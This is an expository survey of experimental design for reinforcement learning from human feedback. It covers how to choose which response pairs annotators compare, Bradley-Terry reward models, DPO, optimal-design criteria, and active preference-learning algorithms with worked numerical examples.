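# Experimental design objectives for reinforcement learning from human feedback

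## Deciding which comparisons people should label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in 2022, and it is now a standard part of training chat assistants. The method works because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

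Human judgements are expensive. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over roughly six weeks. Larger programmes cost millions. Some teams avoid this expense by using another AI model as the judge. Generating responses costs little compared with human labelling, so a developer nearly always has many more pairs of responses than it can afford to have labelled, and must choose which ones people will compare.

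Choosing which measurements to make under a budget is what statisticians call experimental design. The right choice depends on what the labels are for. A developer may want an accurate model of what people prefer, or a language model that gives good answers after training. The two aims would coincide if labels were unlimited, but with only a few thousand, the best pairs to label can differ between them.

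### From one prompt to a trained policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) follow one prompt from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the prompt, a person asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at the model's last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response.

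The two responses in PRISM came from different models, but in RLHF they usually come from the model being trained. This model is called the policy, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The reference policy, π₀, is the model before preference training, usually after some training on answers that people wrote.

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and gathered rankings on about 33,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

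The next step turns the labels into a reward model, a network that scores responses as people would. It needs an assumption about how people choose, and nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a true reward r(x, y) that nobody observes, and

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The formula depends only on reward differences, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt has no observable effect.

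Labels are noisy. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If one response beats another with probability p, two independent annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If every pair were equally hard, 73% agreement would mean a p of about 0.84, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6 under the Bradley-Terry model.

The Bradley-Terry assumption can also fail. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce that cycle. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) therefore defines the "true" rewards as those whose Bradley-Terry probabilities are closest to people's actual preference probabilities.

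To fit the reward model, a developer adjusts its scores s(x, y) to make the observed labels as likely as possible, which means minimising the average of

−log σ(s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the winner of a comparison and y_l the loser. Most theory assumes that the score is a weighted sum of features, numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response. The fit is then an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

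The last step trains the policy. Its goal is the KL-regularised objective,

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

with y drawn from π. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference policy, and β sets the price of moving. During training the reward model's score has to stand in for r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

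The policy that maximises J has a closed form:

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives "Jacob Zuma" 60% and the Ramaphosa answer 40%, and the Ramaphosa answer is better by a reward of 1. With β = 0.5 the optimal policy multiplies its odds by exp(2), about 7.4, and its share rises to 83%. With β = 2 the share rises only to 52%.

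Finding this policy usually takes a reinforcement learning algorithm, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the sum, direct preference optimization (DPO). Solving the closed form for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π⋆(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. It cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing but that difference. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss produces a loss on the policy itself:

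−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x)]).

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates where the policy's implied ranking is more wrong. There is no separate reward model, so only one fitting step lies between the labels and the policy, which is convenient for studying experimental designs.

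### Many pairs, few labels

A common way to build a preference dataset is to generate a few responses per prompt and label either one pair or every pair. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes using the same budget to generate a large pool of responses and then label only the pairs that will help most. One of the paper's simulations has 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, which makes 24,000 possible pairs.

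Their statement of the problem fits most of the literature with small changes. A design D is a probability distribution over all pairs of responses that share a prompt. The developer draws n pairs from D, where n is the label budget, pays people to label them, and trains a policy on the result. The goal is to find the D that maximizes the expected value of J for that policy. Working with a distribution avoids searching every possible subset of 24,000 pairs. Other researchers keep this set-up but replace J with a different quantity.

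A designer chooses which prompts to label as well as which pairs of responses, and Han and colleagues test these choices separately. In one experiment on film reviews, they allocate 175 labels among 1,000 prompts with two responses each. In another, each of 175 prompts gets exactly one label, and they choose which of the 28 pairs among its eight responses to label.

The source of the responses also matters. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice as sampling several responses from the initial model at different temperatures (settings that control randomness) and pairing two of them at random. Lambert stresses that the responses should be on-policy, meaning they come from the model now in training or a close relative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points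 out that the learner in RLHF therefore also influences which examples exist, whereas in textbook active learning the pool of unlabelled examples is given.

Designs also differ in when the pairs are chosen. Scheid and colleagues and Han and colleagues both fix all the pairs before labeling starts, arguing that waiting for an answer before choosing the next pair is impractical with a human workforce. Roy and colleagues use earlier answers to guide later choices, and allow for answers that arrive in batches. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, choose new prompts and pairs from the current policy throughout training, with little gain over random choice. Weekly deliveries from a vendor are an intermediate case, in which a team can revise its design a handful of times.

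### What a set of labels can reveal

Most designs start by using the information matrix to calculate how much a set of comparisons would reveal about the reward.

Suppose that a response's reward is θ₁ times its accuracy plus θ₂ times its brevity, and that the labels are to reveal the two weights. Take a pair whose features differ by the vector d and whose first response wins with chance p. As Liu and colleagues set out, one label on that pair contributes

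p(1 − p) d dᵀ

to the matrix. The second part, d dᵀ, records the direction in which the pair is informative. A pair that differs by one unit of accuracy and nothing else has d = (1, 0), and contributes only to the accuracy entry. A pair with d = (0, 1) contributes only to the brevity entry. If the two responses differ by one unit on both, the label bears on the sum θ₁ + θ₂ and cannot separate the weights.

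The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when both outcomes are equally likely. It shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes certain, because a fully predictable label adds no information. If the true weights are 2 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, the more accurate response wins 88% of the time, and the factor is 0.105 for each label on an accuracy pair, compared with 0.25 for a label on a brevity pair.

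Summing over all labels gives the matrix for the whole design, and with many labels its inverse approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. Suppose there are 100 labels:

| Accuracy pairs | Brevity pairs | Standard error, accuracy weight | Standard error, brevity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.31 | no estimate |
| 50 | 50 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Splitting labels evenly does not make the estimates equally precise. The first row is the more serious case. When both responses in every pair are equally brief, the matrix has a zero on its diagonal, and more labels of that kind provide no information about θ₂.

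Comparing the best responses does not necessarily provide the most information. Scheid and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the two best responses lie close together in feature space. Their difference vector d is short, so a label on that pair provides little information even though its outcome is close to a coin flip. Comparing either of them with a worse but more distant response provides more.

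The value of p depends on the weights that the labels are used to estimate, so it isn't known before labeling. One can use a guess, or collect labels in rounds and update the guess after each round. Scheid and colleagues leave the factor p(1 − p) out of their matrix, so they can compute the design before collecting any labels.

To compare designs, a designer has to reduce each design's matrix to a single number. Classical D-optimal designs minimise the volume of the confidence region for the weights, and G-optimal designs minimise the largest uncertainty about any one prediction. Neither criterion takes into account how the estimates will be used.

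### Four targets

Four quantities compete for the role of objective. They run from the furthest from the finished language model to the closest.

Parameter error, the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones, is the natural target for a statistician and is directly related to the information matrix. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this error scales with the square root of the ratio of features to labels. Their guarantee measures distance through a matrix of the labelled pairs, much like the information matrix without its p(1 − p) factor, so it is weak in directions that the data barely cover.

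The next target depends on the number of wrong predictions, not the size of the errors. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, ask for a fitted reward that picks the truly better response in every pair, with high probability. Under this target, a pair needs no more labels if its reward difference surely lies between 1 and 5, but it does if the difference lies somewhere between −0.1 and 0.2, because either response could still be the better one. In experiments, the usual counterpart is ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher.

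Regret measures the true reward lost by choosing the response that the reward model scores highest. For each prompt, it is the true reward of the best response minus that of the chosen one. Scheid and colleagues use the regret on the worst prompt, while Zhu and colleagues and Roy and colleagues average it over prompts. Scheid and colleagues considered using the probability of finding the best response instead, but decided against it because the top two rewards can be arbitrarily close, in which case confusing the two responses barely lowers the true reward. Zhao and Jun object to regret because a reward model that finds the best of three responses has zero regret even if it ranks the other two in the wrong order, and they hold that alignment needs these finer distinctions as well.

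Small parameter error, in the sense of Zhu and colleagues' guarantee, does not ensure small regret. They construct a problem with four responses in which choosing the highest-scoring response has an average regret of at least 0.1, however many labels are collected. This happens because the data barely cover some responses, so their scores are mostly noise, and choosing the highest score tends to select a response whose score is too high by chance. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each score before choosing fixes this.

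The last target is the optimality gap, J(π⋆) − J(π), which is the value lost by using the trained policy π instead of the best policy π⋆. The closed form implies that this gap equals β KL(π ‖ π⋆), so it directly measures how far the trained policy is from the best one. Han and colleagues design their comparisons to reduce the gap, using a trace criterion that weights uncertainty about each parameter by that parameter's effect on the policy.

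An invented prompt with three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 1.8 and 0, shows how far the four can diverge. The reference policy gives each response the same probability, β is 1, and each policy is optimal for its fitted rewards. The parameters are the three rewards, shifted to average zero because only the differences between them matter.

| Fitted rewards | Parameter error | Wrong pairs | Regret | Optimality gap |
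|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 2, 0 | 0.28 | 1 of 3 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 5, 2.5, 0 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 2, 1.8, −5 | 4.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The fit in the top row reverses the order of two responses whose true rewards are almost equal. It is the worst of the three on wrong pairs and on regret, but it trains the best policy of the three, because swapping the shares of two nearly equal responses does little harm. The middle fit orders every response correctly but exaggerates the lead of the first. Its policy puts 92% on that response, compared with 51% for the optimal policy, and so strays further from the reference policy than the true rewards justify. The bottom fit has the largest parameter error, but most of that error concerns a response that the optimal policy would produce only 7% of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly observe that, in reinforcement learning generally, labels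 are wasted when they sharpen the reward model on behaviour the policy may never show.

Parameter error and wrong predictions are accuracy objectives. Both compare the fitted reward with the true one, and neither changes if the developer chooses a different β or reference policy. The optimality gap is a policy objective because it evaluates the trained policy and depends on both choices.

Regret lies between the two. Like a policy objective, it weights each mistake by the reward lost, but its "policy" simply picks the option with the highest score, with no reference policy, penalty or training. This is roughly how best-of-N sampling works, where a system generates N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The KL-regularised problem also reduces to this as β approaches zero, when the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scored response. In some applications,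 minimising regret is the real goal. Roy and colleagues compare whole language models to send each incoming prompt to the one that will answer it best, so their system only has to make one choice per prompt.

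## Choosing comparisons to estimate the reward precisely

A developer who wants precise reward weights usually starts from one of two classical criteria, D-optimality or G-optimality. Both are functions of the information matrix. Let D(i) be the share of labels that a design gives to pair i, dᵢ the pair's feature difference, and pᵢ the chance that its first response wins. The average information per label is then

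M(D) = Σᵢ D(i) pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢ dᵢᵀ.

After n labels, the weights θ that remain plausible fill an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂,

n (θ − θ̂)ᵀ M(D) (θ − θ̂) ≤ c,

where c depends on the confidence level. The ellipsoid is thin in directions that the labels cover well and long in directions they barely touch. Each axis has a length proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is an eigenvalue of M(D), so the volume is proportional to 1/√det M(D). A D-optimal design maximises det M(D), which makes the ellipsoid as small as possible.

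G-optimality is about predictions. The predicted reward difference for pair i has a variance of about dᵢᵀ M(D)⁻¹ dᵢ / n, which is large when the ellipsoid is wide in the direction of dᵢ. A G-optimal design makes the worst of these variances as small as possible:

minimise over D the largest value of dᵢᵀ M(D)⁻¹ dᵢ.

The two criteria can lead to different designs. In the earlier example, the true weights were 2 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. Suppose every pair in the pool differs by one unit of either accuracy or brevity. The D-optimal design splits 100 labels evenly between the two kinds of pair, which minimises the area of the ellipse. That area is about 8% smaller than with 70 labels for accuracy pairs and 30 for brevity pairs. The G-optimal design is the 70/30 split, which makes the two standard errors equal.

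### When the two criteria agree

If one leaves out the factor p(1 − p), both designs in this example split the labels evenly. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the agreement is general. Let V(D) = Σᵢ D(i) dᵢ dᵢᵀ be the matrix without the factor, let k be the number of features, and let hᵢ = dᵢᵀ V(D)⁻¹ dᵢ. Three statements about a design are then equivalent:

- it maximises log det V(D);
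- it minimises the largest hᵢ;
- its largest hᵢ equals k.

The proof uses the fact that shifting labels towards pair i raises log det V(D) at a rate that depends on hᵢ. The average of the hᵢ, weighted by D, is always k, because it equals the trace of V(D)⁻¹V(D). The largest hᵢ is therefore at least k. Under a D-optimal design it is also at most k, because moving labels towards a pair with hᵢ above k would raise the determinant further.

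In the unweighted problem, log det V(D) is concave, so standard solvers find the best design. The worst prediction variance under that design is proportional to k/n, regardless of how many pairs the pool contains. An optimal design always exists that uses at most k(k + 1)/2 distinct pairs. With 20 features, that is at most 210 of 24,000 possible pairs, and annotators would judge some of them many times.

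Uniform sampling can have much larger error than the optimal design. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with L questions in which only one carries information about one of the features. Uniform sampling assigns one label in L to that question, so the worst squared error grows in proportion to L, while under the optimal design it doesn't depend on L.

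### Designs fixed before labelling

Mukherjee and colleagues' main contribution is to extend this theory to rankings. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons at once, and the designer can't request them separately. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore collect the feature differences from each list into a matrix, add up the prediction variances within the list, and minimise the largest total over all lists. They prove that the Kiefer-Wolfowitz equivalence still holds.

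Their algorithm, Dope, solves the log-determinant problem, samples lists from the resulting distribution, fits the weights to people's rankings, and sorts every list by fitted reward. It drops the terms that depend on the unknown weights, which weakens its guarantees by a constant factor. For a fixed list length, the worst squared prediction error falls in proportion to k²/n. The bound on wrongly ordered pairs falls exponentially with the number of labels, but the rate depends on the square of the reward difference, so pairs with nearly equal rewards need far more labels to order correctly. Mukherjee and colleagues say that the design may not be optimal for ranking.

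They tested Dope on 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset with several model answers to each question, using five answers per question. Dope needed 150 rankings to reach the ranking error that the next-best method had after 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, it needed 300 labels to match what the other methods achieved with 1,000. The labels in both tests were simulated from a linear reward fitted to the real data. Dope assumes a reward of exactly this form, so the tests were easier than learning from real annotations. They also measured only ranking error and did not train a policy.

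Scheid and colleagues apply the same theory to ordinary pairs in a method called ODPO. It computes a feature difference for every available pair and runs the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the pair with the largest hᵢ. ODPO then multiplies each pair's weight by the label budget, rounds up, and sends the whole list to annotators. It fits the reward model only once, after collecting the labels.

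This approach requires having the whole pool at the start. Scheid and colleagues prove that if prompts arrive one at a time and the designer must pick a pair from each, then for some sequences of prompts every method has a regret that never shrinks. Reinforcement learning over many steps, as in robotics, adds another difficulty, because people can compare only behaviour the learner has already produced. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) generate batches of behaviour with randomised policies, then use a greedy optimal design to choose which comparisons people judge.

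### Going after the widest interval

A designer who sees some answers before requesting more can estimate p(1 − p) from them. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) do this with the APO algorithm in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. In each round, APO fits the weights to the labels so far and computes the width of the confidence interval for every pair's reward difference. That width is proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H is the information gathered so far plus a small stabilising term. APO then requests a label for the pair with the widest interval across all prompts. After the last round, it averages the weight estimates from all rounds and picks the highest-scoring response for each prompt.

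APO's rule looks like G-optimality, since it attacks the worst prediction, but it is also close to D-optimality. Adding one label with w = p(1 − p) changes the determinant to

det(H + w d dᵀ) = det(H) (1 + w dᵀH⁻¹d).

Labelling the pair with the largest w dᵀH⁻¹d therefore raises the determinant most, and APO uses the same score without w. For experiments with language models, Das and colleagues simplify further and drop w from H as well. When this version labels one pair at a time, each choice is exactly a greedy step towards the unweighted D-optimal design. In practice it labels a batch of the highest-scoring pairs before updating H, so near-duplicates can fill a batch.

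These rules use only the width of an interval, whereas Zhao and Jun's sign-based design also uses the interval's position relative to zero.

Das and colleagues argue against uniform sampling with a constructed problem that has N prompts and two responses to each. The two responses' features differ by (1, 0) on all but one prompt. On the last prompt they differ by (−½, √3/2), and only a label there would show that the second weight matters. With 1,000 prompts and 20 uniformly chosen labels, there is at least a 96% chance that all the labels are on ordinary prompts and all agree. The fitted reward then picks the wrong response on the last prompt and loses about 6.9 units of reward there.

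The result depends heavily on scoring a policy by its worst prompt. Averaged over the 1,000 prompts, the loss is only 0.007. A developer might still care about the loss on the rare prompt if it described, say, a medical emergency, but the example doesn't show that uniform sampling wastes much of a budget when prompts count equally.

Das and colleagues prove that APO's regret on the worst prompt is at most proportional to √κ · k/√n, up to logarithms, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). If the pool includes a pair with a reward difference of 6, κ is at least 405, so the √κ factor in the bound is at least 20. The conference version (Das et al., 2025) adds a lower bound of order k/√n for one class of problems, which APO matches apart from a logarithm and the κ term.

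Das and colleagues also trained policies, which few studies of these criteria do. In a film-review task with GPT-2, a reward model trained on 5% of the available pairs, chosen by APO, ranked test pairs more accurately than one trained on a random 40%. The policy trained with a reward model from 10% of the pairs, also chosen by APO, beat the policy from the random 40% in about 60% of comparisons. With Gemma 2B on Anthropic's dialogues, APO again beat random selection in about 60% of comparisons, this time with equal numbers of labels. For that test, Das and colleagues built a pool with extra near-ties, where they expected random selection to do badly. The reward model that supplied the labels also judged the final responses.

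### Choosing the annotator as well

Annotators differ in how reliably they pick the better response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the pair and the annotator together. They give each annotator a consistency parameter c for each topic, so that the better of two responses wins with probability σ(c × reward difference). One label then contributes

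c² p(1 − p) d dᵀ

to the information matrix, and the algorithm requests the combination of pair and annotator that raises the determinant most.

A less consistent annotator can be the better choice when the reward difference is large. Suppose one annotator has c = 1 and a more consistent one has c = 2. On a pair with a reward difference of 0.5, the multiplier c²p(1 − p) is 0.24 for the first and 0.79 for the second. On a pair with a difference of 3, it is 0.045 for the first and only 0.010 for the second. The more consistent annotator almost always picks the better response when the difference is that large, so their answer provides little information about its exact size, while the less consistent annotator's occasional mistakes help to estimate it.

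Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of labels grows, the estimate becomes as precise as the D-optimal design allows. Designs that omit the factor p(1 − p), such as those of Mukherjee and Scheid and their colleagues, have no such guarantee. In Liu and colleagues' simulation with five features and 1,000 labels, the average error in the weights was 3.3 with random selection, 1.8 with pair selection that omitted the factor, 1.5 with pair selection that included it, and 1.25 with joint selection. The difference between 1.8 and 1.5 may not come entirely from the factor, because the design that included it also used each annotator's consistency. Mukherjee and colleagues tried an adaptive design that keeps the factor and saw no benefit for pairs. Even the lowest error in Liu and colleagues' simulation is no smaller than the length of the true weight vector, 1.12, so guessing zero for every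 weight would have done at least as well.

Their test on PRISM, the dataset behind the South African example, uses real human judgements. They took 3,072 features per response from Gemma 7B, grouped the annotators into 14 clusters, and estimated each cluster's consistency from past data. Each design then had 5,000 labels. For every question, the fitted reward picked one of two to four responses, and Liu and colleagues recorded the score that a person had given to that response:

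| What the design chooses | Average score, batches of 50 | Average score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Annotators only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Pairs only, with p(1 − p) | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Pairs only, without p(1 − p) | 68.76 | 68.73 |
| Pairs only, by APO | 66.19 | 66.12 |
| Nothing (random) | 68.71 | 69.27 |

Joint selection is the only design that beats random choice in both columns. The designs that choose only pairs do no better than random, apart from a lead of 0.05 in one case, and APO does clearly worse. That conflicts with Das and colleagues' results. The two studies used different pools, base models and sources of labels, any of which might explain the conflict. At least in PRISM, a design that targets precise weights seems to have gained more from choosing which people to ask than from choosing which pairs to show them.

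### Neural reward models and DPO

All of this assumes fixed features and a linear reward, but real reward models are neural networks that learn their own features. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) treats the network's last hidden layer as the features and its final weights as θ. It retrains the whole network after each batch of labels, so the features also change.

Finding the batch with the largest determinant is a hard combinatorial problem, so Shen and colleagues approximate it. For each pair, they compute how much the determinant for the whole candidate pool would change if that pair had slightly less weight, and they label the pairs with the largest effect. This effect is proportional to p(1 − p) dᵀM⁻¹d, the same quantity as in the greedy rule above, except that M comes from the candidate pool.

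They compared eight scoring rules on two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. A strong reward model stood in for the annotators. In each round, each rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. The two D-optimal rules, one of which also took account of earlier labels, gave the best and most stable results overall. They did well both on ranking 500 responses to each test prompt and on the true reward of the top-scored response. They beat, among others, a rule that maximises det V without the p(1 − p) factor and a rule that picks the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50/50.

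The D-optimal rules did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. Retraining takes only a few minutes in Shen and colleagues' set-up, because the reward model is a small network on top of fixed embeddings. They acknowledge that if the embeddings don't capture what people care about, the last layer can't be used to identify informative comparisons.

The same approach works without a separate reward model. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, linearise the DPO objective at the policy's last layer and compute a D-optimal design there. To see why this is possible, suppose that the policy's log-probabilities are θᵀφ(x, y) minus a normalising term, where φ(x, y) are the features of response y to prompt x, and that the reference policy has the same form with weights θ₀. The normalising terms cancel between two responses to the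 same prompt, and DPO's implied reward difference is

β (θ − θ₀)ᵀ (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)).

This is again a logistic regression on feature differences. Their method can choose pairs during annotation or select the most informative part of an existing dataset. The guarantee bounds the worst error in these implied reward differences. *ActiveDPO* (Lin et al., 2026) extends the idea to non-linear rewards and uses the language model being trained as its own reward model when selecting data.

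DPO trains a policy directly, but a D-optimal design for it still has an accuracy objective. The design reduces uncertainty about the policy's weights in every direction, even directions in which an error wouldn't lower the policy's value.

### What precision guarantees about the policy

The case for precise rewards rests on a simple inequality. Suppose every fitted reward r̂ is within ε of the true reward r. Let y⋆ be the best response to a prompt and ŷ the response with the highest fitted reward. Then

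r(y⋆) ≤ r̂(y⋆) + ε ≤ r̂(ŷ) + ε ≤ r(ŷ) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the fit, and the middle step holds because ŷ has the highest score. Picking the top-scored response therefore loses at most 2ε. The optimality gap is also at most 2ε, because the KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so using the fitted rewards changes the value of any policy by at most ε.

Scheid and colleagues use a version of this argument to bound ODPO's regret. The loss on a prompt is at most the error in the predicted difference between the best response and the chosen one. That error is at most the product of two terms. The first measures the error in the weights and is of order √k, up to logarithms. The second is the largest value of √(dᵀV⁻¹d), with V now summed over all n labels, and is about √(k/n) by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem. The regret is therefore at most of order k/√n, up to logarithms.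 They also prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

The upper and lower bounds have matching rates but very different leading constants, 30 for the upper bound and about 0.0017 for the lower. Rewards in this set-up lie between −1 and 1, so regret can never exceed 2. Even without its logarithmic term, the upper bound drops below 2 only when n exceeds 225k², which is about 290,000 labels for the 36 features that Mukherjee and colleagues used for the Anthropic data. The bounds therefore describe how regret scales, but they can't be used to decide whether 5,000 labels are enough.

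The 2ε bound is also loose for a reason that better constants wouldn't fix. It is tight only if the reward model scores the best response too low by ε and a response that is worse by 2ε too high by ε. Most errors are nothing like that. Return to the prompt whose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1.8 and 0, with equal reference probabilities and β = 1. Suppose the first two fitted rewards are correct:

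| Fitted reward of the worst response | 2ε bound | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.17 |

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, so an error of 5 on one response counts as an ε of 2.5. The bound is the same in both rows, but the damage differs by a factor of about 30. The top row is the earlier fit whose error was on a response that the optimal policy rarely gives. In the bottom row, the trained policy gives that response 92% of the time.

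A design that minimises the worst ε uses labels to remove both kinds of error. Suppose that each pair differs in one of ten features, always by one unit, and that seven of the features only distinguish bad responses from worse ones. The unweighted D- and G-optimal designs give each feature a tenth of the labels, so 70% of the labels go to ordering responses that a good policy would hardly ever produce. A few of those labels are useful because they rule out the possibility that a response assumed to be bad is actually excellent. The rest make the reward estimate more precise than it needs to be for finding a good policy.

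Similar precision in every direction is useful if the developer plans several uses for the reward model. A reward model used to train policies with different values of β, or to score responses from models that don't exist yet, has to be accurate over a wider range of responses. The D-optimal design is a reasonable choice when the developer can't predict which responses will matter.

The guarantee also requires small errors on every response the policy could choose, but the labelled pairs may not cover all of those responses. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, the error in the weights fell as labels accumulated, yet the policy that always took the top-scored response kept losing about the same amount of reward. By the 2ε argument, this can happen only if the error stays large on some of the available responses. Zhu and colleagues had constructed a similar failure for a fixed dataset, and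 choosing the labels by D-optimality did not prevent it in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

Their remedy, a pessimistic policy, follows Zhu and colleagues. For each candidate policy, it considers all the reward weights in the confidence ellipsoid and takes the ones that make the policy look worst. It then picks the policy with the best worst case. In a linear model, this amounts to subtracting

γ √(φ̄ᵀ M⁻¹ φ̄)

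from the policy's estimated reward, where φ̄ is the average feature vector of the responses it would give and γ shrinks roughly as 1/√n. This margin prevents the kind of error in the bottom row of the table. Liu and colleagues prove that the average reward lost by this policy falls to zero at a rate of about 1/√n.

Their bound multiplies γ by the uncertainty about the features of the best policy's responses, so uncertainty about responses that the best policy avoids no longer counts directly. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) combines a G-optimal design over prompts and responses with two steps of on-policy DPO, and its bound on the error in the weights also depends on the optimal policy, through a matrix. Both designs still aim for precision throughout the feature space, whereas the trace criterion accounts for the effect on the policy when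 choosing comparisons.

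## Choosing comparisons to predict every preference correctly

A reward model used only to rank responses needs the right sign for each reward difference, but not precise weights. Zhao and Jun look for a design that gets every sign in the pool right, with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few labels as possible. They assume a linear reward on fixed features and rule out exact ties, because no number of labels could resolve them.

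### Interval width relative to the margin

Call the true reward difference of pair i its margin, mᵢ = dᵢᵀθ. After n labels from a design D, the error in the predicted margin is, with high probability, at most

C √(vᵢ(D)/n), where vᵢ(D) = dᵢᵀ M(D)⁻¹ dᵢ

and C grows slowly with the number of pairs and the required confidence. The predicted sign is right whenever this error is smaller than |mᵢ|. All the signs are therefore right if

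n > C² × the largest value of vᵢ(D)/mᵢ².

The best design minimises that largest value, which amounts to minimising the worst ratio of interval width to true margin, whereas G-optimality does not take the margin into account.

The earlier example with accuracy and brevity shows how much the margin matters. Let the true brevity weight be 0.5, since a weight of 0 would make every brevity pair a tie. Accuracy pairs then have a margin of 2 and brevity pairs a margin of 0.5. The last column gives the number of labels at which both margins are at least two standard errors from zero:

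| Design | Accuracy pairs | Brevity pairs | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 50% | 50% | 136 |
| G-optimal | 69% | 31% | 220 |
| Sign objective | 12% | 88% | 78 |

The G-optimal design's 220 labels reduce both standard errors to 0.25. The sign design leaves the accuracy weight with a standard error of 1.0, which is small enough to tell that a weight of 2 is positive.

The same ratio appears in earlier work on a more general problem. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (Mason, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021) studies how to find all the points where an unknown function exceeds a threshold, such as the parts of a channel deep enough for ships, from as few noisy measurements as possible. When the function is linear, the paper's lower bound contains the ratio with the distance from the threshold in place of the margin. Predicting preferences is a version of this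 problem in which the threshold is zero and each measurement is a yes-or-no answer.

### Labelling in rounds

The best design depends on the margins, which nobody knows before labelling. Zhao and Jun's algorithm approximates it in rounds:

1. A warm-up stage follows the unweighted G-optimal design and produces a first estimate of the weights.
2. Each round has a precision target ε, which starts at 1 and halves from one round to the next. The algorithm uses the latest estimate to compute a design that brings the error on every unsettled pair below ε. Annotators label the chosen pairs, and the algorithm refits the weights.
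3. A pair is settled once its estimated margin is further than ε from zero, because an error smaller than ε can't reverse its sign.
4. When no unsettled pairs remain, annotators label all the pairs from the rounds a second time, and the algorithm fits the final reward model to the fresh labels.

A settled pair can still receive labels in later rounds if its features make it informative about an unsettled pair. The relabelling at the end is necessary because the choice of pairs during the rounds depends on earlier answers, and the confidence bound holds only when it doesn't.

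Up to logarithms, the main term in the number of labels is proportional to ρ, the smallest achievable value of the largest vᵢ(D)/mᵢ². A pool with large margins therefore needs few labels, whereas the k/√n bounds for APO and ODPO don't depend on the pool's difficulty. Zhao and Jun believe theirs is the first label guarantee for this problem that does. Ji, He and Gu (2024) had already proved a bound of order k²/Δ² labels for achieving low regret, which doesn't require predicting the right sign for every pair. Here Δ measures how far the best response to a prompt is above the others.

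The algorithm is impractical as written, because with 20 features and a 5% chance of failure, the warm-up alone requires more than five million labels. In their simulation, which has 15 features, Zhao and Jun use a warm-up of 75 labels instead.

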